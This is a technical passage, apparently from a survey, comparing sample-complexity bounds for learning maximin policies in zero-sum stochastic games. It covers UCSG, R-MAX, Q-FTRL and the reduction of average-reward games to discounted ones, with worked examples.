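This works because both players are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run each does almost as well as with the best single action in hindsight. Suppose each falls short of this by at most d per round. The best row in hindsight would give Player 1 at least the value of the matrix game on average, so Player 1's actual average payoff is at least the value minus d. Because Player 2 also falls short by at most d, that payoff is at most d more than Player 1's average mixture would get against Player 2's best column. The mixture therefore gets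 at least the value minus 2d against every column, so it is 2d-maximin.

Q-FTRL needs about T³/ε² rounds at each of the T steps, up to logarithms, for a total of order

T⁴S(A + B)/ε².

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of order T⁴S·max(A, B)/ε², so the rate is the best possible for games whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Replacing AB with A + B reduces 10,000 to 200 when each player has 100 actions, but only 25 to 10 when each has five, and the logarithms can then outweigh the saving. The bound for Q-FTRL contains the fourth power of a logarithm, while the plug-in bound contains only the first. With T = 100, ε = 1, δ = 0.05, 20 states and five actions each, the logarithm for Q-FTRL is about 36 even without the theorem's unspecified constant, because it contains K itself. The three extra powers then multiply the bound by nearly 50,000, though Q-FTRL may need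 far fewer samples in practice.

An earlier method, V-learning, also replaced AB with A + B, and it needs no simulator because the players learn by playing complete games. Li and colleagues give its rate as T⁶S(A + B)/ε² transitions. V-learning can't settle the values of later steps before learning the earlier ones, so its final policy depends on the history of play as well as the current state and step. A later method by Daskalakis and colleagues removes this dependence on history, but its bound grows with T¹¹ and S³, according to *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

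### Getting a stationary policy with A + B

Q-FTRL returns a separate table of probabilities for every step. To use a finite-horizon method in a discounted game, one can cut the game off once the remaining rewards are negligible and treat the step number as part of the state, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The cutoff given there is

T = (1/(1−γ)) · log(2/((1−γ)ε)),

or about 530 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. With 20 states, the policy then has 10,600 rows instead of 20.

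A simple argument turns this into a stationary policy. Suppose the T-step policy is within d of maximin from every state. Its mixture for the first step must then be within about d of optimal even if later play is worth the full value of the game, since no continuation can guarantee more. Player 1 can use this first mixture at every step and loses at most about d each time, or d/(1−γ) in total. For a total loss of ε, d has to be (1−γ)ε, which gives a rate of order

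S(A + B)/((1−γ)⁶ε²).

So for a fixed γ, learning a stationary policy does not require a number of samples that scales with AB. But with γ = 0.99, this rate is lower than the plug-in rate only if each player has more than two million actions. No published method appears to combine scaling with A + B, the cubic rate and a stationary policy in the discounted game.

The closest recent result is by a different Zhang. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies two players who learn during a single run of a discounted game and see only the states, their own actions and their own payoffs. Both use a stationary policy at each moment, and the bound applies to these current policies, so no averaging over past ones is necessary. To reach an ε-Nash pair, the bound requires a number of steps of order

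(A + B)⁴(L + 1)/((1−γ)⁹ε⁴),

where L is the bound on travel times in the strict diameter condition, which the eleven-state game fails. The fourth power of A + B is always larger than AB, so this doesn't settle the question for a learner with a simulator.

### Which method to use

The rates in this table omit constants and logarithms.

| Situation | Method | Transitions | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
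| Simultaneous moves, few actions, or rewards that may change | Plug-in with a smooth solver (Zhang and colleagues) | SAB/((1−γ)³ε²), for ε up to 1/√(1−γ) | Stationary |
| Turn-based, any accuracy | Plug-in with perturbed rewards (Cui and Yang) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | Stationary and pure |
| Turn-based, ε below 1, little memory | Variance-reduced Q-learning (Sidford and colleagues) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | Stationary and pure |
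| Simultaneous moves, many actions, fixed horizon | Q-FTRL (Li and colleagues) | T⁴S(A + B)/ε² | Depends on the step |
| The same, without a simulator | V-learning | T⁶S(A + B)/ε² | Depends on the history |

For a discounted game with simultaneous moves, the plug-in method is the natural first choice unless the players have very many actions. If one player has only two or three actions, AB is less than three times A + B, so adaptive sampling helps little.

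## Learning an average-reward policy by controlling both players

Without a simulator, a learner can observe a state again only by bringing play back to it, which is easier when it controls both players. For average reward, Wei and colleagues gave what they believe to be the first sample bounds in this setting that are polynomial in 1/ε. Their algorithm, UCSG (Upper Confidence Stochastic Game), extends UCRL2, the one-player algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, and produces a stationary policy for Player 1. Its only inputs are the states, actions, rewards, run length and failure probability δ, so it needs no estimate of D or H.

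### One phase of UCSG

UCSG divides the run into phases, and both players keep to fixed stationary policies within a phase. Each phase goes as follows.

1. For every triple (s, a, b), the learner counts how often each next state has followed it and turns the counts into estimated probabilities.
2. Around each estimate, the learner builds a confidence set of all the probabilities that the counts don't rule out. A game is plausible if all its transition probabilities lie in these sets.
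3. Player 1 picks the plausible game with the highest average value, together with a maximin policy for it.
4. Player 2 takes Player 1's policy as given and picks the plausible game and the response that together give Player 1 the lowest average reward.
5. The players follow these policies until the phase has doubled the number of visits to some triple.

The confidence sets in step 2 combine two limits. After n visits to a triple, the first lets the estimated probabilities of its next states differ from the true ones by at most √(2S ln(1/δ₁)/n) in total, where δ₁ = δ/(2S²AB log₂ T) for a run of T steps. The second applies to each next state separately. Like Bernstein's inequality, it accounts for the variance, so it is much tighter for probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose the players of the eleven-state game have tried row 3 against column 1 in the good state 1,000 times and landed at the start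 every time. In a run of a million steps with δ = 0.05, the first limit alone would allow a 27% chance of going somewhere else. The second allows at most about 3% for any one other state. With probability at least 1−δ, the true game is plausible in every phase.

Step 3 looks like a search through infinitely many games, but one larger game can replace them all. In this game, Player 1 chooses an action and also, within the confidence sets, the transition probabilities. Given a list v of state values, the matrix entry for row a and column b is

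r(s, a, b) + the highest expected v of the next state that any plausible probabilities allow.

A small linear program computes the entry by moving as much probability as possible to the states with the highest v. Early in the run, almost any game is plausible. Row 3 in the eleven-state game might pay 1 and lead straight back to the good state, for an average of 1, so Player 1 tries it. After row 3 has led to the start enough times, no plausible game makes it attractive, and Player 1 stops playing it.

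Wei and colleagues solve the larger game by value iteration, which they call extended because of the extra choice. They repeat v → val{r + Pv} until all the values rise nearly equally, and the common rise is the average value. In a game that moves in a fixed cycle, however, the rises may never even out. If two states alternate, with reward 1 in the first and 0 in the second, the values go (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), and the two states take turns rising. The remedy is the aperiodicity transform, also called the Schweitzer transform, which mixes each new list with the old one:

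new v = (1−α) · val{r + Pv} + α · v.

This is equivalent to a game in which, with probability α at each step, the state stays the same and the reward is zero. With α = ½, the two states' values are (0.5, 0) after the first round and (0.75, 0.25) after the second. Both rise by 0.25 in the second round, and dividing by 1−α gives the correct average of 0.5. The milder diameter condition ensures that the iteration converges, because Player 1 can always choose the true transition probabilities in the larger game and move between states as in the true game.

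The iteration stops when the rises differ by at most (1−α)/√t, where t is the step at which the phase begins. Player 1's policy is then within 1/√t of optimal for the larger game, so planning becomes more exact as data accumulate. Planning also becomes less frequent, because each triple's count can double only about log₂ T times in a run of T steps. With 500 triples and a billion steps, the learner plans at most about 15,000 times.

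### Why the players have unequal roles

Player 1 looks for a policy that does well against every response. Player 2 only looks for the response that could most lower the average reward of Player 1's current policy, so it may play in a way that would do badly against any other policy.

To see why this helps, let U be what Player 1's policy guarantees in the game that Player 1 picked, and let L be the average reward in the game that Player 2 picked, under the response that Player 2 picked. If the true game is plausible, U is at least ρ, up to the planning tolerance, because Player 1 could have picked the true game. Likewise, L is at most what the policy really guarantees, because Player 2 could have picked the true game and a best response in it. So

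ρ − (what the policy guarantees) ≤ U − L + 2/√t.

U is a worst case over all of Player 2's policies in the game that Player 1 picked, so it is at most what Player 1 would get in that game against the response that Player 2 actually uses. Therefore U − L is at most the difference between the results of the same two policies in two plausible games. These games have the same rewards, so any difference comes from the transition probabilities of triples that the two policies use. If the difference is large, the learner has poor estimates for some of these triples, and playing the phase provides observations of them. UCSG can also compute U − L, and uses it to pick the final policy.

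In the eleven-state game, suppose Player 1 has settled on the coin toss in the good state, and the learner has tried column 1 against both rows thousands of times but column 2 only ten times. In some plausible games, column 2 often sends play back to the start, and Player 1 would lose about 6 in reward each time. Player 2 therefore plays column 2 until the learner has enough samples to rule this out. The learner may hardly ever test row 3 against column 2. Even if that pair led back to the good state, row 3 would still be a bad choice against column 1, so Player 1 has no reason to play it.

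An opponent who played column 1 on every visit would never expose such a weakness. Player 2 might not expose it by playing its own maximin policy either, because that policy does not depend on the mistakes in Player 1's current policy. Wei and colleagues compare their approach with a 2016 method by Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen for finding the best first move in a two-stage game. That method also concentrates on one player's worst case. A learner who also wants a policy for Player 2 has to run UCSG again with the roles swapped.

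### The two sample bounds

Up to logarithms and with high probability, the number of steps at which Player 1's policy is more than ε short of maximin is at most:

- D³S⁵AB + D²S²AB/ε² if the strict diameter condition holds (Theorem 7.1);
- DS²AB/ε³ if the milder condition and its mirror condition both hold (Theorem 7.2).

For a game with S = 20, AB = 25 and D = 10, and with ε = 0.05, Theorem 7.1 gives about 8 × 10¹⁰ steps and Theorem 7.2 gives 8 × 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nearly all the steps in Theorem 7.1 come from the term without ε, as the other term is only 4 × 10⁸. Theorem 7.2 also applies under the strict condition, since that implies the other two. For this game, Theorem 7.1 gives the smaller bound only when ε is below about 0.01.

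The difference between the theorems lies in the proofs, since the algorithm is the same.

### Where the third power of 1/ε comes from

To prove Theorem 7.2, Wei and colleagues divide the run into blocks of T steps and compare the total rewards over a block. Replacing a long-run average by a T-step average introduces an error of at most D/T per step, apart from the planning tolerance. This error enters the proof twice, once for the game that Player 1 picked and once for the game that Player 2 picked. Both errors have to stay below a fixed fraction of ε, so T has to be of order D/ε. They set T = D/(2ε), which is too short because D/T is then 2ε. Blocks of 4D/ε steps would fix this and change only the constant in the bound.

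The rest of the shortfall must come from errors in the transition probabilities. If the policy is more than ε short and the block approximation accounts for at most half of that, these errors have to shift the total for a typical block by an amount of order εT. Adapting a one-player result of Dann and Brunskill from 2015, Wei and colleagues show that the total can be off by more than e in at most about

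T²S²AB/e²

blocks. With e = εT, the block length cancels and S²AB/ε² blocks remain. Each of them has T steps, so the number of steps is of order

T · S²AB/ε² = DS²AB/ε³.

Two of the three powers of 1/ε thus come from averaging, as usual, and the third comes from the length of a block. The example has about four million bad blocks of roughly 200 steps each.

The proof bounds the number of bad blocks by sorting the triples by two quantities, importance and knownness. Importance measures the expected number of visits to a triple during the block, and knownness compares the number of past visits with that expectation. The estimated total can be far off only if many triples are important but poorly known. In that case the players will probably visit some of them during the block, which improves the learner's knowledge, so this can happen in only a limited number of blocks.

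### The cost of the strict condition

Under the strict condition, every pair of stationary policies keeps visiting all the states, and the proof of Theorem 7.1 can compare long-run averages without blocks. After n visits to a triple, the total error in its transition probabilities is about √(S/n). Each time the players use the triple, this error costs at most √(S/n) times the span of the bias, which is of order D. Over L steps, the costs add up to an amount of order DS√(AB·L). If the policy is more than ε short at all L steps, the total shortfall is at least εL. Hence

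εL ≤ DS√(AB·L), so L ≤ D²S²AB/ε²,

again up to constants and logarithms.

This argument works only if the span is also of order D in the plausible games, where travel times might be much longer than in the true game. Wei and colleagues prove that travel times at most double if every transition probability is within 1/(8DS²) of the truth. With S = 20 and D = 10, that is an accuracy of 1 in 32,000. Reaching it takes on the order of D²S⁴AB visits to each state. Each visit may take D steps, and there are S states, which gives the first term, D³S⁵AB. The learner needs this many steps even for a very rough policy.

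A learner who knew D in advance could avoid the first term by considering only plausible games in which no pair of policies has a span above D. But Wei and colleagues know of no practical algorithm for searching only those games. The first term may also be much larger than UCSG needs in practice, since it comes from a general bound on how errors affect travel times.

### How R-MAX compares

Brafman and Tennenholtz had already proved a polynomial bound for average-reward games in 2002, for a learner who does not control the opponent. Their algorithm, R-MAX, starts from a model in which every triple leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The learner computes and follows the best T-step plan for this model, rather than a stationary policy. Once the learner has visited a triple enough times, it marks the triple as known and replaces the fictitious transition with the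 observed frequencies.

Brafman and Tennenholtz show that, whatever the opponent does, such a plan either earns nearly the optimal reward or has a fair chance of trying an unknown triple. The opponent can prevent learning only by keeping play among the known triples, where the model is accurate and the learner therefore receives about the reward calculated for the plan.

This is a guarantee about the reward the learner receives. Some triples may remain unknown forever because the opponent never plays their columns, and the learner can then settle on a policy that is good against this opponent but isn't maximin.

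R-MAX also needs the ε-return mixing time of an optimal policy as its horizon T. If this time is unknown, Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest trying T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. The reward eventually becomes nearly optimal, but the learner never finds out when to stop. With one player, the learner can often tell that the model is good enough by bounding the chance of reaching an unknown triple, but in a game that chance depends on the opponent.

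Wei and colleagues give the bound for R-MAX as T³S²AB/ε³. Taking D/ε as the mixing time turns this into

D³S²AB/ε⁶,

or 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps in the example, 800,000 times as many as in Theorem 7.2. Even that figure flatters R-MAX. As its designers specify it, the learner marks a triple as known only after about (4ST/ε)³ visits. With T = 200, this is 3.3 × 10¹⁶ visits per triple, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ for all 500.

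This number is larger than it needs to be, partly because the proof uses a loose bound. Brafman and Tennenholtz use the fact that K visits bring the error in a probability below K^(−1/3), but errors of averages normally shrink like K^(−1/2). A sharper inequality would replace the cube in (4ST/ε)³ with a square, up to a logarithm. The number of visits per triple would then fall to about 10¹¹, which is still far more than UCSG needs.

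### The gap to the one-player lower bound

*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) cites a lower bound of order SAD/ε² for one-player problems, which holds even if the learner has a simulator. The bound also holds for games that satisfy the milder condition, because adding a Player 2 whose actions have no effect turns a one-player problem into such a game. The following table applies the bound to the example, with A = B = 5.

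| Bound | Order | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSG, strict condition | D³S⁵AB + D²S²AB/ε² | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| UCSG, milder and mirror conditions | DS²AB/ε³ | 8 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| R-MAX, with mixing time D/ε | D³S²AB/ε⁶ | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| One-player lower bound | SAD/ε² | 4 × 10⁵ | 10⁹ |

The comparison with Theorem 7.2 isn't quite fair. If Player 2 has no influence, the mirror condition requires every policy of Player 1 to keep visiting every state, and hard one-player problems need not have this property. Games that satisfy both conditions may therefore need fewer samples than the lower bound.

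At ε = 0.05, the upper bound in Theorem 7.2 is 2,000 times the lower bound. This factor is SB/ε, or 20 · 5 · 20. The extra S arises because the proof requires accurate estimates of whole lists of transition probabilities. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) avoids it for one player with a simulator, with a bound of SAH/ε². It is unclear whether the B is necessary, for the same reason as in discounted games. The 1/ε comes from the blocks.

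Without a simulator, we should expect to need extra steps to travel between states. For a single player who has to learn by playing, Tuynman and colleagues give an algorithm with a bound of SAD²/ε², which is D times the rate they reach with a simulator for small ε. In the example, the bound is 4 × 10⁶ steps.

They also prove that without a simulator, no bound can be polynomial in S, A and H alone. For example, suppose a player earns a reward of 1 per step in a main state and falls into a side state with probability p per step. In the side state, one action returns the player to the main state at once, and the other keeps the player there forever with no reward. The span is at most 1, because a player who knows the right action loses only one step of reward. But a learner needs about 1/p steps to reach the side state even once, and a wrong guess there reduces the long-run average to 0. With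 a simulator, one query for each action is enough to find the right one. So without a simulator, the number of samples also depends on the diameter, even when the span is small.

### Later work on the same problem

Most later research on self-play, where an algorithm chooses both players' actions, has moved to finite-horizon games, which end after a fixed number of steps. In *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021) observe that all the recent self-play work they cite assumes a finite horizon. One example is the Nash-UCRL algorithm in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021). It uses optimism for both players, in games whose transition probabilities are a linear function of d unknown parameters. Its regret grows in proportion to the product of d, the length of the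 game and the square root of the total number of steps, which matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Some research in that setting now aims to use less memory. According to *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier algorithm Nash-VI has the same sample complexity as the paper's new method, but Nash-VI's memory use grows with S²AB times the length of the game.

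These results don't carry over directly to average reward. With a finite horizon, each game ends and a new one begins, so no mistake can trap the players permanently.

The most relevant progress on average reward is for a learner who doesn't control the opponent. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues improve UCSG's regret bound under the milder condition by applying the optimality equation directly instead of cutting the run into blocks. This suggests that the third power of 1/ε in Theorem 7.2 is avoidable too. If the improvement carried over to a learner who controls both players, the usual conversion would give a rate of H²S²AB/ε², which for the game in the table is at most 4 × 10⁸ steps at ε = 0.05 and 10¹² at ε = 0.001. But they prove no bound for finding a maximin policy. Their regret bound is also an average over games drawn from a known prior, and it requires a known limit on the span.

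### Exploring together

In UCSG, the two players compete even while they collect data, so the bound needs the mirror condition, which the eleven-state game fails. A learner who controls both players could have them cooperate to collect data and then compute a policy. This might also settle the case that Wei and colleagues leave open, where the players can reach every state only by working together.

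Two cooperating players act as one player with AB actions, so methods for exploring one-player problems apply. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) provides a suitable method, GOSPRL. The learner specifies how many samples to collect for each state and action. GOSPRL treats all states that still lack samples as goals and plans the quickest route to any of them, assuming the most favorable plausible transition probabilities. On arrival, it takes an action that still lacks samples. If estimation errors make the route fail, a doubling rule like UCSG's triggers a new plan.

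With AB joint actions, collecting M samples takes about

MD + D^(3/2)S²AB

steps, up to logarithms. The second term is the cost of learning to find one's way. The factor D in the first is unavoidable in general, as Tarbouriech and colleagues show with a problem in which the samples are all D steps away. It can be very pessimistic, though. In the eleven-state game, collecting N samples of each of the 66 triples takes only 72N to 74N steps for players who know the way, because almost every step along the road is itself a useful sample.

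Tarbouriech and colleagues don't discuss games, but a short argument turns their samples into a maximin policy if the average-reward optimality equation has a solution and the learner knows an upper bound H on its span. Suppose the estimated probabilities for each triple are off by at most η in total. Replacing true probabilities with estimated ones then changes the expected value of any list v with span at most H by at most ηH/2. The learner searches for the list v and the highest number g for which

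val{r + P̂v} ≥ g + v

in every state, where P̂ stands for the estimated probabilities and the span of v may not exceed H. The true bias satisfies this inequality with g = ρ − ηH/2, so the learner finds a g at least that high. By the cancelling argument for the average-reward equation, the corresponding stationary policy guarantees at least g − ηH/2 in the true game. It is therefore within ηH of maximin.

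Making ηH equal to ε takes about SH²/ε² samples of each triple. With SAB triples and up to D steps per sample, the total is of order

DH²S²AB/ε².

The search for v may take a lot of computation, but it needs no further samples. Under the milder condition, H is at most D, so the bound for the game in the table is at most 4 × 10⁹ steps at ε = 0.05. This bound is five times the one in Theorem 7.2, but it doesn't require the mirror condition and grows only as 1/ε². For the eleven-state game, where H is 6, the bound is about 10⁸ steps. The bound also covers the version of the Big Match with a 1% chance of return per step, which fails the milder condition.

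If the equation has no solution, cooperation cannot help. For example, the Big Match can be changed so that play can leave the won state whenever Player 1 agrees and the lost state whenever Player 2 agrees. Two cooperating players can then get from any state to any other in at most two steps and learn the whole game almost at once. But in actual play neither player would ever agree, so the average value is still ½ and every stationary policy of Player 1 still guarantees only 0.

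## Solving the average-reward game through a discounted one

Every discounted game has a stationary maximin policy, and a learner with a simulator can find a good approximation to it. The learner could therefore pick a discount factor γ close to 1, solve the discounted game and use the resulting policy in the average-reward game. This works in the eleven-state game for every γ above 0.933, but it fails in the Big Match for every γ. The span H of the bias explains the difference and determines how close to 1 γ must be.

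### How close to 1 the discount factor has to be

Suppose the average-reward optimality equation, val{r + Ph} = ρ + h, has a solution with span H. Let Player 1 use a stationary policy that is e-maximin in the discounted game, where e is an error in the total discounted reward. Then in the average-reward game this policy loses at most

(1−γ)(H + e)

per step.

The proof starts with a lower bound on the discounted value. Shift h so that its largest entry is 0 and its smallest is −H, and consider the list

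W = ρ/(1−γ) + h.

Shapley's operator turns W into matrix games with entries r + γρ/(1−γ) + γPh. Since Ph is never positive, γPh is at least Ph, and therefore

val{r + γPW} ≥ γρ/(1−γ) + val{r + Ph} = γρ/(1−γ) + ρ + h = W.

So the operator never lowers W in any state, which makes W a sub-solution. Raising the operator's input never lowers its output, so applying it repeatedly to W produces lists that never decrease in any state. These lists converge to the discounted value V\*, so V\* ≥ W ≥ ρ/(1−γ) − H in every state.

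The other half of the proof turns this into a statement about the long run. Let Player 2 answer Player 1's policy with the stationary policy that does most damage to the average reward. The total discounted reward V under these two policies is still at least ρ/(1−γ) − H − e in every state, because the policy is e-maximin against every response. V also satisfies V = r + γPV, where r and P average over both players' random choices. Now average both sides over the states, weighting each state by the share of time that play spends there in the long run. One more step of play does not change these shares, so V and PV have the same average, and

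average reward = (1−γ) · (average of V) ≥ ρ − (1−γ)(H + e).

The argument applies to any game whose optimality equation has a solution. It does not require a bound on travel times, so it also covers games that fail the diameter conditions.

In the eleven-state game, H is 6. At γ = 0.99, the sub-solution gives 54 at the start, where the true discounted value is 54.3. With exact planning, γ = 0.9917, an effective horizon of about 120 steps, guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 per step. The guarantee is cautious here. At γ = 0.95 the bound is 0.3 but the actual loss is zero, and at γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.6 but the actual loss is 0.3.

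### Why the Big Match escapes

The Big Match has no finite H, because the gap between the discounted values of its won and lost states grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

If Player 2 always plays Right, play ends up in the lost state. The long-run average of V in the averaging step is then the value of that state, 0, however high V is in the match. A discounted policy is safe in the long run only if its value is high in every state where play might settle, not just where the game starts.

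In the version with a 1% chance of return per step, the span is 100, and the reduction guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 once γ reaches 0.9995. At that γ, the discounted game's solution is a policy that stops with probability 1/97 and guarantees an average of 0.488, a loss of 0.012. At γ = 0.99, the discounted policy stops with probability 1/52 and guarantees 0.334. If the chance of return is 0.01% instead, the span is 10,000, and the same guarantee requires γ = 0.999995.

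### A sample bound for the average-reward game

To get a policy that loses at most ε per step, the learner can set 1−γ = ε/(2H) and allow a total discounted error of e = H. The loss is then at most (ε/(2H)) · 2H = ε. An error as large as H is acceptable because it is spread over an effective horizon of 2H/ε steps.

The plug-in method of Zhang and colleagues needs on the order of SAB/((1−γ)³e²) simulator calls. Substituting the two choices gives 8SABH/ε³, so the order is

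SAB · H/ε³.

This bound follows from their discounted theorem and the reduction, but they don't state it. Like the theorem, it requires a smooth solver. With S = 20, AB = 25, H = 10 and ε = 0.05, it gives 4 × 10⁷ calls, leaving out the factor of 8, the theorem's own constant and the logarithm. For the same numbers, UCSG's bound is 8 × 10⁸ steps without a simulator, which is larger by a factor of S.

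The discounted theorem applies only to total errors up to 1/√(1−γ), which here is √(2H/ε). An allowed error of H is within this limit if ε is at most 2/H, or 0.2 in the example. For a larger ε, the learner has to reduce e to the limit, and the number of samples is then of order SABH²/ε².

Turn-based games have no such restriction, because Cui and Yang's version of the plug-in method covers every total error. The number of samples is therefore of order SAH/ε³ throughout. The variance-reduced method of Sidford and colleagues fits the reduction badly because it covers only total errors below 1. It would have to solve the discounted game far more accurately than necessary, which would take on the order of SAH³/ε³ samples, a hundred times as many when H = 10.

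### How one-player research removed a factor of 1/ε

The rate for one player was once 1/ε³ too. As Zurek and Chen recount, Jin and Sidford first studied the discounted reduction in 2021, for problems in which the starting state soon stops mattering under every policy. In 2022 Wang and colleagues reached SAH/ε³, where H is the span. The known lower bound grew only as 1/ε², so one could have suspected that discounting caused the gap.

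The fault lay in the discounted bound. Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, proved that once γ is at least 1 − 1/H, a discounted one-player problem needs only about

SAH/((1−γ)²e²)

samples, so that the span replaces one of the three effective horizons. With 1−γ = ε/(2H) and e = H, this becomes SAH/ε². For 20 states, five actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.05, the requirement falls from 8 × 10⁶ samples to 4 × 10⁵.

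This is consistent with the cubic lower bound, which applies to problems whose span grows with the effective horizon. In the hard example for that bound, the values of a rewarding state and a dead state differ by about half the effective horizon. In an average-reward problem, the span stays fixed as γ approaches 1. Zurek and Chen accordingly describe the improvement as a quadratic dependence on the effective horizon for a fixed problem.

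A short calculation shows where the saving comes from. Let g be the discounted value under fixed policies minus its smallest entry, so that g lies between 0 and some G. Rewards are at most 1, so the value equation implies that γ times the expected g of the next state is at least g − 1. Let v be the variance of the next state's value. It equals the expected square of the next g minus the square of the expected g, and the inequality just stated gives

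γ²v ≤ γ · E[(next g)²] − g² + 2G.

When we add these up along the path with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, the squares of g cancel, and the weighted sum of the variances is at most 2G/(γ²(1−γ)). Without knowledge of the span, the upper bound was of order 1/(1−γ)².

G is of order H for the optimal values. Because W is a sub-solution, V\* is at least ρ/(1−γ) − H in every state. The symmetric argument, with the smallest entry of h set to 0, gives an upper bound of ρ/(1−γ) + H. The optimal values of any two states therefore differ by at most 2H.

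After N queries, the total error is of order √(H/N)/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives an error per step of about √(H/N), in which γ no longer appears.

That answers part of an objection by Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*. They argue that average-reward problems need their own theory because discounted guarantees usually grow as a power of the effective horizon, and any power above the first still diverges after rescaling by 1−γ. The objection is a good one for the policy-gradient methods they study, whose discounted bounds grow with up to the fifth power of the horizon, but for the plug-in method the divergence came from a loose analysis.

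In November 2026, Zurek and Chen settled the one-player rates up to constants, for learners who fix the number of queries in advance. With n queries per state-action pair, they use an effective horizon of √(nH/log(8SA/δ)), and with probability at least 1−δ the resulting policy loses at most

802 · √(H log(8SA/δ)/n)

per step. Earlier versions of the reduction had an extra logarithm of n, which the bracketing argument removes.

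They also show that a learner can skip discounting altogether. The direct plug-in method solves the estimated problem for average reward and picks a policy that is optimal for the bias as well. If the diameter is at most D, it loses at most

54 · √(D log(24S³A/δ)/n).

This corresponds to SAD/ε² samples, and their lower bound shows that no method that fixes its queries in advance can do better over all problems with diameter D. The diameter is at least as large as the span, so the discounted route has the better rate, but its proven constants are larger. For 20 states, five actions, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and H = D = 10, the theorem for the discounted route requires about 2.5 × 10¹² samples and the one for the direct route about 2 × 10¹⁰. The discounted theorem gives the smaller number only if D is more than about 130 times H. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimize the constants, so this comparison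 is weak evidence about which method does better in practice.

### The same rates with two players

Lee (2026), in *Dual-Anchoring Accelerates Stochastic Fixed-Point Iteration*, gives a bound for average-reward games with simultaneous moves and describes it as the first explicit bound of its kind for a learner who samples every triple in each round. The only structural assumption is that the optimality equation has a solution. The method does not use discounting or estimate transition probabilities. It keeps a list Q with one value per triple. In each round it draws one next state for every triple, computes the reward plus the value of the next state's matrix game in Q, and mixes a small fraction of the result into Q. It then moves Q by slightly less than the change between this mixture and the previous round's. This adjustment, which Lee calls dual anchoring, speeds up convergence.

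If applying the undiscounted Shapley operator would raise every entry of the list by at least c and at most c + d, the usual cancelling argument shows that Player 1's policy guarantees an average reward of at least c and Player 2's policy concedes at most c + d. Both policies are therefore within d of optimal.

Lee proves that the expected value of d falls below ε after about (M/ε)³ rounds, or SAB(M/ε)³ samples, where M grows in proportion to the span. The proven M exceeds 500,000 for a span of 10 and 500 triples. The guarantee holds on average over runs, not with high probability. In an experiment on a ring of 1,002 states, where neither player has a choice, d fell to 0.054 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.104 for ordinary Q-learning.

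Lee notes that the 1/ε³ dependence matches a lower bound, but that bound is for a much wider class of fixed-point problems, so it does not rule out 1/ε² for games.

In fact, most of the one-player proof carries over to the plug-in method for games. Zhang and colleagues required a smooth solver because the learned policy depends on the samples, but an inequality offers another way round. Let V̂ be the value of the estimated discounted game. Player 1's learned mixture is optimal in the estimated matrix games, so whatever Player 2 does,

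expected reward + γP̂V̂ ≥ V̂.

Replacing P̂ with the true P changes the left side only by the one-step error in V̂. Summing along the path shows that, in the true game, the learned policy guarantees at least V̂ minus the discounted sum of these errors. The calculation does not use the learned policy's value in the estimated game against the true best response.

The remaining step is to bound the one-step errors in V̂. The grid argument of Agarwal and colleagues does this, since it now needs only V̂, and not the policy, to change smoothly. The variance calculation still holds because it used the value equation only as an inequality, which V̂ satisfies up to the one-step error. Applying the argument to the fixed list V\* shows that V̂ is close to V\*, so the span of V̂, like that of V\*, is of order H.

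The result is a rate of order

SAB · H/ε²

up to logarithms, for any exact solver and a known H. In the example that is 2 × 10⁶ simulator calls instead of 4 × 10⁷. Like the H/ε³ bound, this is a derivation and not a published theorem. Compared with the one-player lower bound of SAH/ε², it leaves a gap of B.

The step that gives the sharp logarithm still needs a new argument. Zurek and Chen's bracketing relies on a single action determining the value of a state, but in a game with simultaneous moves that value depends on several joint actions.

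### When the span is unknown

The learner needs a value for H before it can choose γ. A guess ten times too high requires about ten times as many samples. A guess that is too low is worse, because the guarantee fails without any visible sign. Suppose a learner in the eleven-state game aims for ε = 0.2 and guesses H = 1. The rule 1−γ = ε/(2H) then gives γ = 0.9, so Player 1 stays at the start forever and loses 0.3 per step.

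The discounted values themselves can reveal the mistake. By the averaging step, an e-maximin policy guarantees at least (1−γ)(min V\* − e) per step. The same step applied to Player 2's discounted policy shows that the average value of the game is at most (1−γ) max V\*. The loss is therefore at most

(1−γ)(max V\* − min V\* + e),

whatever the true span is. In the eleven-state game at γ = 0.9, the values run from 2.32 on the first road state to 6 in the good state, so the bound is 0.37, which is above the target of 0.2. The learner can raise γ and try again, with an allowance for the errors in the estimated values. If the optimality equation has a solution, the difference between the values never exceeds 2H, and the bound eventually falls below ε. In the Big Match it stays at 1 for every γ.

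For one player, Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, reach the optimal span-based rate, up to logarithms, without knowing the span H. Their method uses a statistical test to choose among roughly log n discount factors. If it used the sharper 2026 theorem, not knowing H would introduce an additional log log n, and Zurek and Chen don't know whether this can be avoided. The direct plug-in method needs no such test, but its rate contains D instead of H.

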